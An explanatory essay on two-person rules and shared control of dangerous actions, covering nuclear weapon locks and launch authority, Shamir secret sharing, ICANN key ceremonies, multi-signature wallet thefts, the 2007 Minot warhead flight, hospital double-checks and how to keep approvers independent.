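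Wiesner found that hundreds of American weapons in countries such as Greece and Turkey had only token guards. He also worried that an American commander under attack might use the weapons, assuming that Washington would approve if it knew how bad things were. Kennedy responded with National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered permissive action links (PALs) for the nuclear weapons deployed with NATO. A PAL is a coded lock that somebody must open before the weapon can be armed. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by an engineer who worked on weapon safety, dates the memorandum to 6 June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis. Anderson, however, presents it as a reaction to the crisis.

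Many military officers disliked the idea because they feared losing their independence and feared that a faulty lock or a missing code would disable weapons in a war. Stevens recalls that the engineers developing PALs kept the work among a few people because it was so sensitive with the armed services. Installation was slow. According to Anderson, about half of the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks twenty years after development began.

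The earliest locks were mechanical. Some used a five-number combination so that two people could split it, each knowing two of the numbers plus the middle one. Later PALs were electronic switches deep inside the weapon, with codes of up to 12 digits. They lock the user out after a few wrong guesses, and other devices can disable the weapon if someone tampers with it. Commanders can release a chosen batch of weapons while the rest stay locked. The designers had to ensure that a technician who unlocked one bomb to change its battery wouldn't learn the code for all the others.

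PALs differ from the devices that prevent accidents. After a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs, engineers realized that an accidental fall can affect a bomb in much the same way as a deliberate drop. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes the "unique signal" they added, an electrical pattern that a fire or short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The signal shows that a person meant to arm the weapon, while a PAL code shows that the person had permission. According to Anderson, American policy requires authorization, intent and the right physical environment, such as the acceleration of a missile flight, before a warhead can detonate.

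Under a two-person rule, anyone attempting an unauthorized launch needs at least one accomplice. A coded lock can stop any number of people working together if none of them has the code. According to Blair's article in Time, unauthorized people aboard an airborne command post had access to the book of unlock codes in 1993 because its custodian had mishandled it.

### The dispute over the eight zeros

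Blair (2015) also claims that the code on Minuteman missiles protected nothing until 1977, because the panel that enabled the missiles had to be set to 00000000, the crews all knew this, and they had to confirm the setting as part of their launch checklist. If he is right, the crews already had everything they needed for a launch, and the only protection against a conspiracy was that too few officers would join.

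The Pentagon told the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair replied by quoting the Air Force's own manuals. According to the manual in force in June 1973, the code switches would be at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That wording leaves open whether crews would change them in a war, but Blair points out that the launch checklist had no step for entering another code. A crew member just turned the enable switch. The March 1978 manual added a step for inserting an unlock code.

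Blair's best evidence is the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. The command wanted to let one crew member sleep during a shift, which meant relaxing the two-person rule, so it needed another safeguard. According to the passage Blair quotes, it decided to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code, which the crew would then receive only in a launch order.

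This passage strongly supports Blair on the most important safety question, whether crews could enable their missiles without a code from outside. It doesn't mention zeros, and people still disagree about what the zeros were for. Anderson notes that some people think the zeros were only a "use control" code, which signals intent, and not the authorization code. The Pentagon's denial may depend on a distinction like this, but it does not explain why the command had to remove a code from the control centres in 1977.

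### Splitting a secret with mathematics

If only one person knows a secret code, he can misuse it, and if he dies, nobody can use it. Anderson says that American planners became more concerned about losing access to the codes in the late 1970s, when they feared that a Soviet strike could kill the country's leaders and leave its weapons intact but unusable. They wanted a backup system in which certain combinations of officials or commanders could unlock weapons together. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented a way to do this, called secret sharing, in 1979.

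Giving two people random-looking numbers that add up to the code is safer than giving each of them half of it. Someone who knows four digits of an eight-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities left to try, instead of 100 million, while someone who knows only one of the two numbers learns nothing about the code. But both people must then be available, and the code is lost if either of them loses a number.

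Shamir's method works for any k-of-n rule. For a 2-of-3 rule, it relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Suppose that the secret is 7. The person setting up the scheme, known as the dealer, picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11).

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is the value of y when x is 0. The dealer gives each of the three holders a different point on the line:

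- At x = 1, y is 10, so the first share is (1, 10).
- At x = 2, y is 13, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the second share is (2, 2).
- At x = 3, y is 16, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the third share is (3, 5).

If the first two holders meet, they see y change from 10 to 2 as x goes up by one. That change of −8 equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from the first share gives 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third holders would also find a slope of 3, and going back two steps from the second share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which also equals 7 modulo 11. The first and third shares give the same answer.

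The first holder learns nothing about the secret from their share alone. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9; and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 11 remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the holder has. Real systems replace 11 with a prime so large that guessing the secret is hopeless.

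For a general k-of-n rule, the dealer replaces the line with a curve,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘxᵐ (modulo p), where m = k − 1.

Here s is the secret, p is a prime number larger than both s and n, and the dealer picks the other coefficients at random. Any k points determine the curve and therefore the secret, while k − 1 points are consistent with every possible secret.

The method can also give some people more weight than others. Anderson imagines that Britain wants any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals to be able to use a weapon if the prime minister is dead. The dealer hides the code at a point in space, draws a random line through it and gives each minister a point on the line. The dealer then gives each general a point on a random plane that contains the line. Two ministers can find the line and the other permitted groups can find the plane,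 and either is enough to recover the code.

Basic secret sharing assumes that people report their shares honestly. In the 2-of-3 example, if the second holder claims to have (2, 3) instead of (2, 2), the calculation gives 6 instead of 7. The first holder then has the wrong code, but the second knows how much the share was changed and can work out the right one. Adding the third share would show that the three points do not lie on a line, but not which of them is false. Later versions of the method let holders check one another's shares.

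Splitting a code mathematically also does not prevent one person from later acquiring more than one share. Anderson points out that a commander's death should not leave his deputy holding two. Banks face the same risk when an employee who holds one key covers for a colleague who holds the other.

### Agreeing once and agreeing every time

Once two of the three holders have worked out that the secret is 7, either can use it again alone. Secret sharing controls who can obtain a secret, so it may require a second person only for the first use, whereas two clerks with different vault keys must both turn up every time. Nuclear codes have the same limitation as secret sharing. Anderson notes that if a president releases the codes for some weapons in a crisis and then calls off the attack, the military needs a way to recode those weapons.

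A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that stores a key and uses it to sign or decrypt data without revealing it. Its owner can require several people to insert smart cards before it will work. The owner may also use secret sharing to protect a backup of the key in case the machine breaks. The people who hold the backup shares have more lasting power than the card holders, because enough of them could recreate the key elsewhere.

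The internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, depends on a key protected in this way. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with the translations, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. ICANN, which manages the key, keeps it in modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. It normally holds a "key ceremony" four times a year to sign the working keys for the coming months with the root key. Each site has seven trusted volunteers from outside ICANN, and three of them must help activate the module. Seven other people hold shares for restoring the key from a backup, and five of them must take part to restore it. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies, and the participants compare a digital fingerprint of the data to confirm what the module is about to sign.

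These precautions have occasionally disrupted the ceremonies. ICANN postponed one by several days in February 2020 because a faulty lock kept its staff out of a safe. Two months later, the pandemic prevented volunteers from travelling. Some of them sent the keys to their smart-card boxes to ICANN staff and watched by video, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. This kept the system running, but it temporarily gave staff physical control of box keys that the rule was meant to keep from them. ICANN has used the current root key since 2018. It generated a replacement in April 2024 and plans to switch to it on 11 October 2026.

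Multi-signature cryptocurrency wallets need no shared key because each approver has a separate private key. In a 2-of-3 Bitcoin wallet, the spending rule lists the three corresponding public keys and requires signatures from two of them. One person proposes a payment, two people sign it, and the computers that run the Bitcoin network check both signatures before accepting it. Each signature covers a particular payment, so nobody can reuse it for another. A related method, the threshold signature, uses shares of one key to produce a single signature without reassembling the key.

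Consent should cover what is ordered as well as who orders it. Anderson gives an example of a code that fails to do this. A commander sends orders as three-digit numbers. Even numbers mean "attack Russia", odd numbers mean "attack China", and a genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who doesn't know the secret remainder has only a one-in-337 chance of forging an order. But if he intercepts 012, which means "attack Russia", he can add 337 and send 349 instead. That number passes the check but is odd, so the missiles go to China.

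Modern digital signatures prevent this kind of alteration. But they cannot ensure that an approver understands what she is signing. Thieves have emptied multi-signature wallets by showing signers one transaction while getting them to sign another. An approver therefore needs a trustworthy display of the exact action, and her consent should expire if nobody uses it promptly. Amazon's cloud service, for example, lets customers require several approvals for sensitive operations and sets a time limit on each request.

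The approval rule also needs protection. In many multi-signature wallets, the approvers who can make a payment can also change the list of approvers or the threshold. Two of three owners could remove the third and then lower the threshold so that either of them can spend the money alone. An administrator who can reset everybody's smart cards could also act alone. Changing an approval rule should therefore require at least as many people as the most dangerous action it controls.

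## Keeping approvers independent of one another

Locks and split codes can force two people to take part in an action, but not to judge it independently. If both rely on the same mistaken schedule, or each assumes the other has checked, a 2-of-2 rule protects little better than a single approver. It may do worse if people take more risks because they believe someone else is checking.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts and officials wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. An added guard may bring down the whole system, a form of common-cause failure. Guards may leave the work to one another. And an organization may run greater risks because it feels better protected. All three reasons also apply to approvers.

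### How an extra guard can make a site less safe

Sagan explains common-cause failure with aircraft engines, in one of the passages quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine keeps a plane flying when another stops, but any engine can also catch fire and destroy the rest. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are of this catastrophic kind. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that each engine fails on one flight in ten. A plane with n engines then crashes with probability

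1 − 0.96^n + 0.06^n.

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine fails catastrophically, and the last gives the chance that all of them merely stop. With one engine, the result is 10%. A second engine lowers it to 8.2%, but a third raises it to 11.5%, which is worse than with one. According to Sagan, Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines.

Hiring more guards makes it more likely that one of them secretly works for thieves. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Sagan and the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The risk comes from the access that goes with the job. An approver who can only approve or refuse requests cannot rob a vault alone, but one who also knows the combination might.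 Adding approvers is therefore safer when their role gives them no other access.

Sagan's second problem, social shirking, arises because people, unlike engines, know when they have backups and may do less as a result. In his example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on that assumption and is very different if each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job, which is 1 − (1 − e)^n for n guards who are each effective with probability e.

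| Guards | No shirking | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 91.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 55.6% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0% | 91.2% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are useless. Bunn finds this implausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently think the guards help. But the two versions nearly agree about the second guard, who adds 9 to 12 percentage points instead of the 19 expected if the guards were independent.

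Bunn also describes ways in which larger guard forces can help. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A very small force may also have too few people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks. Bunn noted that nobody had published data on how strong any of these effects were. Thirteen years later, at a Stanford event recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said the exchange had shown both men that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking.

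Sagan illustrates his third problem, overcompensation, with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. On the night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the booster, wanted to postpone because of the cold, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. The cold had made both rings less resilient, and both failed.

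Sagan concludes that the backup encouraged the managers to take a risk they would otherwise have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that NASA had come to treat risky operations as acceptable unless somebody could prove them extremely unsafe, and that the worried engineers lacked the data to do so. The managers' own recollections support Sagan's account, but the two explanations are compatible. We also cannot tell from one disaster how often backups encourage recklessness.

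In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three problems on a computer. Common-cause failure made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted guards and made the common-cause problem worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common-cause failure. These results follow from the model's equations, so they show how the problems could interact but not how large they are at a real site.

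### Six warheads and one wrong schedule

On 30 August 2007, the Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. Crews at Minot Air Force Base had been removing warheads from cruise missiles so that B-52 bombers could carry the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base. Each bomber took two pylons, racks of six missiles that hang under the wings. On that flight, the missiles on one pylon still had their warheads.

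The mistake began when the munitions squadron decided to prepare a different pylon for the flight but did not update the slides that its supervisors used in meetings, according to *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Air Force general Raaberg's account of his inquiry. A week later, the supervisors planned the next week's work from the old information. The wrong pylon number went from the slides to the wing's official schedule, and from a supervisor's notes to a whiteboard in the office of the team that would move the missiles.

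That team was supposed to start by checking every missile in the storage shelter, shining a flashlight through a small window to read the label on the payload. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), this should take about 45 minutes. The team had opened the shelter, which held five pylons, and towed one away within 22 minutes. One sergeant said he had asked a colleague whether the pylon was "good to go" and been told it was. A driver who was there saw nobody checking it or carrying a flashlight. The pylon also lacked the paper signs that marked the other one as safe to ferry.

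After the first check, procedure called for three more, by the crew towing the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the bomber's own crew. None of them found the warheads. A controller who authorized the move could have looked up the pylon in a database that listed its warheads, but he had never been trained to do so. The bomber's radar navigator was supposed to inspect all 12 missiles but looked at only one, which was on the disarmed pylon.

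One person, a supervisor in the maintenance bay, did object, telling the deputy head of the handling section by telephone that the pylon had never been through her shop. He couldn't find it on a schedule, so he called the team at the shelter, who told him he had the wrong one. He then found the pylon on another schedule and on the whiteboard, decided that the team was right and let the move continue. He had sought a second opinion, but both sources that reassured him repeated the original mistake.

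At least six people missed a chance to stop the transfer: two sergeants, a driver, the deputy head of section, the controller and the navigator. The bomber landed at about 11:30 a.m., and the unloading team arrived at about 8:30 p.m., according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That team followed the procedure, looked at the missiles and found the warheads. The error had lasted about 36 hours, according to the Washington Post, as quoted by the Center for Public Integrity.

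A former National Security Council official told the Los Angeles Times, in *How warheads made an unplanned flight*, that these were "faults that never were to line up on a single day". Raaberg summed up the supervisors' failure as "too much trust and no verification". Four independent checks that each missed one error in ten would all miss the same error only once in 10,000 times. But these checks were not independent, because everyone believed that the missiles were disarmed and so had the same reason to skip the inspection.

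Earlier changes had also weakened the checks. The Defense Science Board found that crews had begun hitching up the trailer before the first inspection was finished, to save time. The Air Force still had crews sign for long-range missile warheads by serial number each time the warheads changed hands, but it had dropped this practice for bomber weapons. Some crew members did not think the instruction to "verify" a payload required them to look at it. The board recommended bringing back the signatures, which are useful because the signer has to go and read the serial number.

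### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals provide better statistics, because nurses give thousands of doses and many hospitals require a second nurse to check the riskier ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows that answer, perhaps because the first has asked, "This is five millilitres, isn't it?"

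Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a paediatric hospital. The nurses nearly always carried out the required double-checks. But the checks were rarely independent, and primed checks were no better than single checks at reducing the number or severity of errors. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

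Nurses' voluntary double-checks were associated with fewer and less serious errors, according to the summary of the study on Patient Safety Learning's hub. Nurses may have paid more attention to checks they chose to make, or those who asked for a check may have been more careful to begin with. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers only observed the nurses and did not assign the checks at random.

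Other research gives only modest support for double-checking. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Across the reviewed studies, nurses followed it for 52% to 97% of doses. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether checks were independent or primed, so there is little evidence about independent checks, which ought to work best.

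In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices argues that a lack of good studies is no reason to give up independent checks, and recommends using them selectively. This is fair, since the failure of a primed check does not discredit an independent one. But when a hospital requires independent checks and its staff perform primed ones, they do the extra work without getting the protection of an independent check.

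An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, gives an idea of how much protection is lost. It found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a reduction of 29%. If the second nurse had independently caught nine errors in ten, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3.

In simulated emergencies involving children, the second check was even less effective. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff made before the double-check and could still have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and approved it, so a checklist would have shown that step as checked by two people.

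### When two people cheat together

Approvers can be dishonest as well as careless or misinformed, and a rule that makes them work together also gives them a chance to collude.

The psychologists Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi used dice to study dishonesty in pairs in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015). One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then rolled a die in private and reported the result. If the two reports matched, each player received the matching number in euros. Honest players would match about 17% of the time. The pairs reported a match about 82% of the time, roughly one and a half times the rate for people who rolled both dice alone. Matches were much less common when only one player stood to gain from them.

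Bribery experiments have also cast doubt on the "four-eyes principle", the anti-corruption rule that two officials must make a decision together. Jan Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) reports that corruption increased when participants decided in pairs instead of alone.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for a real approval rule. The sums were small, nobody risked prison, and the dice game paid people only if they matched, so it rewarded collusion directly. A real official who suggests a bribe must worry that his colleague will report him. But the experiments show that a second person's presence is not enough to keep people honest. Weisel and Shalvi's results also suggest making sure that the second approver gains nothing when the action goes ahead. A bank that pays both the salesman and the risk officer a bonus for each completed loan gives them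 the same kind of incentive to collude that the dice game gave its players.

Rotating the pairs may help too, since two people who seldom work together have less time to build trust and return favours. But rotation also reduces competence. At Minot, several of the supervisors in charge of the schedule were new to their jobs or standing in for someone else.

### Many signatures, one false picture

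Honest, careful approvers can also all make the same mistake if someone deceives them. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from a multi-signature wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, in what was then the largest theft of its kind. Three approvers signed the transaction that let the thieves take the money, because their screens showed a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

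Smaller thefts had already exposed the same weakness. In July 2024 the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million from a wallet that needed four of six signatures, including one from a separate company that helped look after the funds. Three months later Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost about $50 million from a system that any three of 11 signers could control.

Requiring more approvals would have made little difference in these cases, just as adding missile crews would not stop a forged launch order that passed every check. Involving another company doesn't guarantee a separate view of what is being approved either, since an outside company's signature did not prevent the WazirX theft. WazirX and that company later disagreed about whose systems were at fault.

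It would have helped if one signer had worked out the transaction's effect from the raw data, using a different device and different software from the other signers. The unloading crew at Barksdale did the equivalent when it looked through the window of each missile instead of reading the schedule. One approver with a separate source of information may therefore be a better safeguard than several who rely on the same one.

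### The cost of a second person in the laboratory

A second person can also be a hazard. In 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organizations, killing five people. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory in Maryland who had spent unusually long hours alone there at night. He died before prosecutors could charge him. The case led to proposals that nobody should work alone with the most dangerous pathogens.

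Some scientists and safety specialists objected that the rule would make laboratories less safe. Each additional person in a high-containment laboratory is one more who could be infected. Workers at the highest level of containment wear bulky air-fed suits that make it hard to hear and move, and a companion with no task could get in the way of someone handling a needle or an infected animal. The rule would also take up the time of scarce trained staff.

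Critics also doubted the security benefit. A nuclear warhead is large and has a serial number, but a thief needs only a trace of a living culture to grow more. A colleague nearby might not notice the theft, or might not know enough about the experiment to recognize an unauthorized step. Supporters replied that a companion can summon help if a researcher collapses or tears a suit, and that the chance of being seen may deter a thief.

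Watching by video keeps the observer out of danger, but the observer cannot intervene physically and may stop paying attention after months without incident. A second person in the room is easier to justify for opening a freezer of stored pathogens than for a whole day of experiments, because opening the freezer takes a few minutes and gives the observer something definite to count.

### Designing for independence

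A designer should first identify what could make all the approvers wrong at once, then give at least one of them a source of information that it would not affect. For a transfer of weapons, one approver could work from the schedule while another reads the serial numbers. For a payment, one could use the invoice while another calls the supplier on a number from another source.

The approvers should also answer to different people, as the British and American keyholders for the Thor missiles did. If an organization, such as a bank or a company developing AI, cannot use an approver from another employer, it can at least choose one from a separate chain of command, so that the approver's pay and promotion do not depend on the person making the request.

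Each approver should record an answer, with a reason, before seeing anyone else's. They can then discuss their answers, which often uncovers facts that one of them missed, but the record should keep the first answers. Software can easily enforce this independence by hiding the first decision until the second is recorded.

A refusal needs to have an effect. The maintenance supervisor at Minot was right to object, but the deputy head of the handling section settled the matter without calling her back to tell her what he had found. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move at once if the deputy had called. A better rule would have halted the transfer from the moment she objected until somebody had inspected the missiles. People who refuse in good faith also need protection from punishment, even when they turn out to be wrong. Otherwise, their colleagues will learn from cases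 like Harold Hering's to consent.

Finally, the rule should be reserved for the few dangerous actions that need it, because requiring a second approval for everything uses up the attention those actions need. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Donald Norman (2004) adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three: the most dedicated workers will get around a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons that nurses skip checks.

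### Measuring independence

An auditor can start by checking the records for approvers who never refuse. Someone who has refused none of 2,000 requests may have seen only good proposals, but the auditor should find out. The auditor can also hide the first approver's answer from the second on a random selection of requests. If the second approver refuses noticeably more often when she can't see the answer, she has probably been copying. A door log showing that crews finish a 45-minute inspection in 22 minutes is also a warning sign.

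Planted test cases provide more direct evidence. The auditor submits requests that approvers ought to refuse and makes sure that approving them has no effect. Suppose there are 100 such cases and each of two approvers wrongly passes ten. If their mistakes are independent, about one case should get past both, and four or more would do so less than 2% of the time. If eight get past both, the approvers' mistakes are correlated, and under the copying formula given earlier, the second approver is behaving as if she copied the first 78% of the time. The cause might also be a shared source of information or a few especially difficult cases, so the auditor should look at which cases both approvers missed.

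A short run of successes proves little, since a pair of approvers who catch all 30 planted cases could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%. Tests that people expect also overstate performance. Bunn notes that guards in mock attacks know when the exercise is happening, and that this hides effects such as shirking.

Minot had repeatedly passed its main nuclear inspections, and Raaberg found no clear sign in them of what was coming. The one hint came on 25 June 2007, when two members of a weapons handling crew failed a surprise evaluation of how they entered a nuclear storage shelter and checked the missiles inside. Nine weeks later, the sergeant from that crew was on the team that towed out the six warheads.

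## Giving the decision to one person: United States presidential launch authority

The Air Force required four separate checks on the missiles that left Minot, but the president alone can decide to use such weapons. President Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for this arrangement and that "history had given him this power". *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces that history. Truman claimed the power to restrain generals, and the government only later justified it by the need to act quickly.

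### How the president came to decide alone

In July 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the directive that led to the attack on Hiroshima. George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, and the secretary of war approved it. It ordered the Air Force to drop the first bomb on one of four cities once the weather allowed after about 3 August, and more bombs as soon as they were ready. President Truman did not personally order the attack, and nobody needed his consent for each bomb. He went along with the plan, and Groves later described his part as "one of noninterference".

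That changed on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote back by hand, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Japan had offered to surrender that morning, which gave Truman a practical reason to stop the atomic bombing. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he didn't like killing "all those kids".

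Marshall's note gave Truman a veto. The military was ready to drop the bomb but now needed his consent. The note did not help a president launch an attack quickly.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 backed up this veto with physical control. It moved the bombs from the Army to a new civilian commission of five presidential appointees and let the president decide when the commission should hand weapons to the armed forces. Once the armed forces had them, the Act did not require his approval for each use. The bombs had no coded locks, so anyone who held one could set it off, and keeping them away from the military was the only dependable way to enforce the president's veto.

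In July 1948, with Soviet forces blockading Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised the question of giving the military custody of atomic bombs. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. On 16 September, the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of the paper NSC-30, which let the president decide to use atomic weapons in wartime whenever he thought it necessary, so he could now order their use as well as veto it.

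Truman would not share that right with allies. In 1943, Britain and the United States had agreed that neither would use atomic weapons against anyone without the other's consent, a 2-of-2 rule for governments. The 1946 Act ended that agreement. In November 1950, Truman said publicly that using the bomb in Korea was under "active consideration", and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. Truman said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later agreements with Britain and NATO promised consultation but added conditions such as "if time permits". Britain's key to the Thor missiles gave it a firmer veto than any of these promises did, but only over those missiles.

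Former defense secretary William Perry and Tom Collina write that the president was originally given control of nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to using them quickly. In the late 1940s, the Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, so a few hours' delay in the White House hardly mattered. By 1957 it planned to be ready in two hours. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949, and its missiles would eventually be able to reach the United States in about half an hour. If the president alone could authorize retaliation, the military had to get his answer before the missiles landed. The government built its warning and communications systems to make that possible.

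### From a warning to a launch

Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. The United States designed its launch procedure mainly for the first kind.

Satellites detect the heat from an enemy missile's engines almost as soon as it takes off. The data goes to Strategic Command, to the Pentagon's command center, and to NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Ground radars can pick up long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch. Heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so they are independent in a way the checks at Minot were not, and a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both.

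If the warning looks real, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference until the president joins by secure line. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect him immediately. The head of Strategic Command would brief him on his options. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, might also advise him if officers could reach them. When the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command center opens a more formal "decision conference".

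A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes. Planners simplified the book after President Carter complained that it was too complicated for a quick decision, and one of President Clinton's aides compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Lawyers review the options while planners prepare them. The president may ask for a new option, but planners could prepare only a small strike quickly, and lawyers would have to review that too. If missiles are reported to be on their way, the president may also wait to see whether they land.

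To give an order, the president identifies himself with a code on a card known as the "biscuit". The code does not unlock any weapons. The command center then sends the crews an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes for authenticating the order and unlocking the weapons. The crews check the message and launch under their own two-person rules, after which nobody can recall the missiles.

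The Congressional Research Service and Knight-Boyle give the following estimates.

| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Missile flight from Russia to the United States | 30 minutes |
| Missile flight from a submarine near the US coast | 15 minutes |
| Time for the president to decide | Less than 10 minutes |
| Sending the president's order to the crews | 1 minute |
| Firing land-based missiles after the order arrives | As little as 2 minutes |
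| Preparing submarine missiles to fire after the order | 15 minutes |

Suppose missiles are on their way from Russia and the president wants to launch US land-based missiles before they are hit. If he waits for radar confirmation at ten minutes and the order takes three minutes to send and carry out, 17 minutes remain for officers to assess the attack, find the president and brief him, and for him to decide. If the missiles come from a nearby submarine, they have at most 12 minutes, even if the first satellite warning reaches the president instantly. President Reagan wrote of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

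A president would have only minutes to decide because an attack could destroy the land-based missiles and the command system. American submarines at sea might survive, so a president willing to rely on them could wait much longer. The deadline therefore comes partly from the enemy's missiles and partly from the United States' choice to keep the option of launching its most vulnerable weapons before they are hit.

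No such deadline applies when the president approaches the military unprompted. He might want to strike a country that has not attacked, or to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war that is going badly. The order would go through the same command center and be sent out as the same coded message. Officers would have time to ask questions, but the president would still not need anyone's consent.

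### Predelegation

A rule with only one approver fails if that person is dead or out of reach. An enemy that killed the president in a surprise attack might prevent any retaliation. Presidents in the early Cold War guarded against this through predelegation, which gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances.

At a meeting in February 1956, President Eisenhower suggested to his advisers that a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would surely use every weapon he had. In April, Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to other major attacks if they had no time or no means to contact him. He worried about giving the commanders too much freedom and was closely involved in drafting the instructions.

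These conditions were less strict than they sound because communications often failed. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote that the Pacific commander in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. The commander had also passed similar authority to officers below him, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii. If Ellsberg was right, a routine radio failure could have met one of the two conditions for starting a nuclear war.

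Predelegation also brings back the unilateralist's curse, since any one of several commanders can act. Suppose ten commanders have this authority and, in a severe crisis, each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that a major attack has begun and the president is unreachable. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 1%. A false report that reached all ten could be worse, because several might act on it together.

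McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned ten days after Kennedy took office in January 1961 that a commander who faced a major Russian military move and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". But Kennedy left the instructions in force, and they still applied during the Cuban missile crisis.

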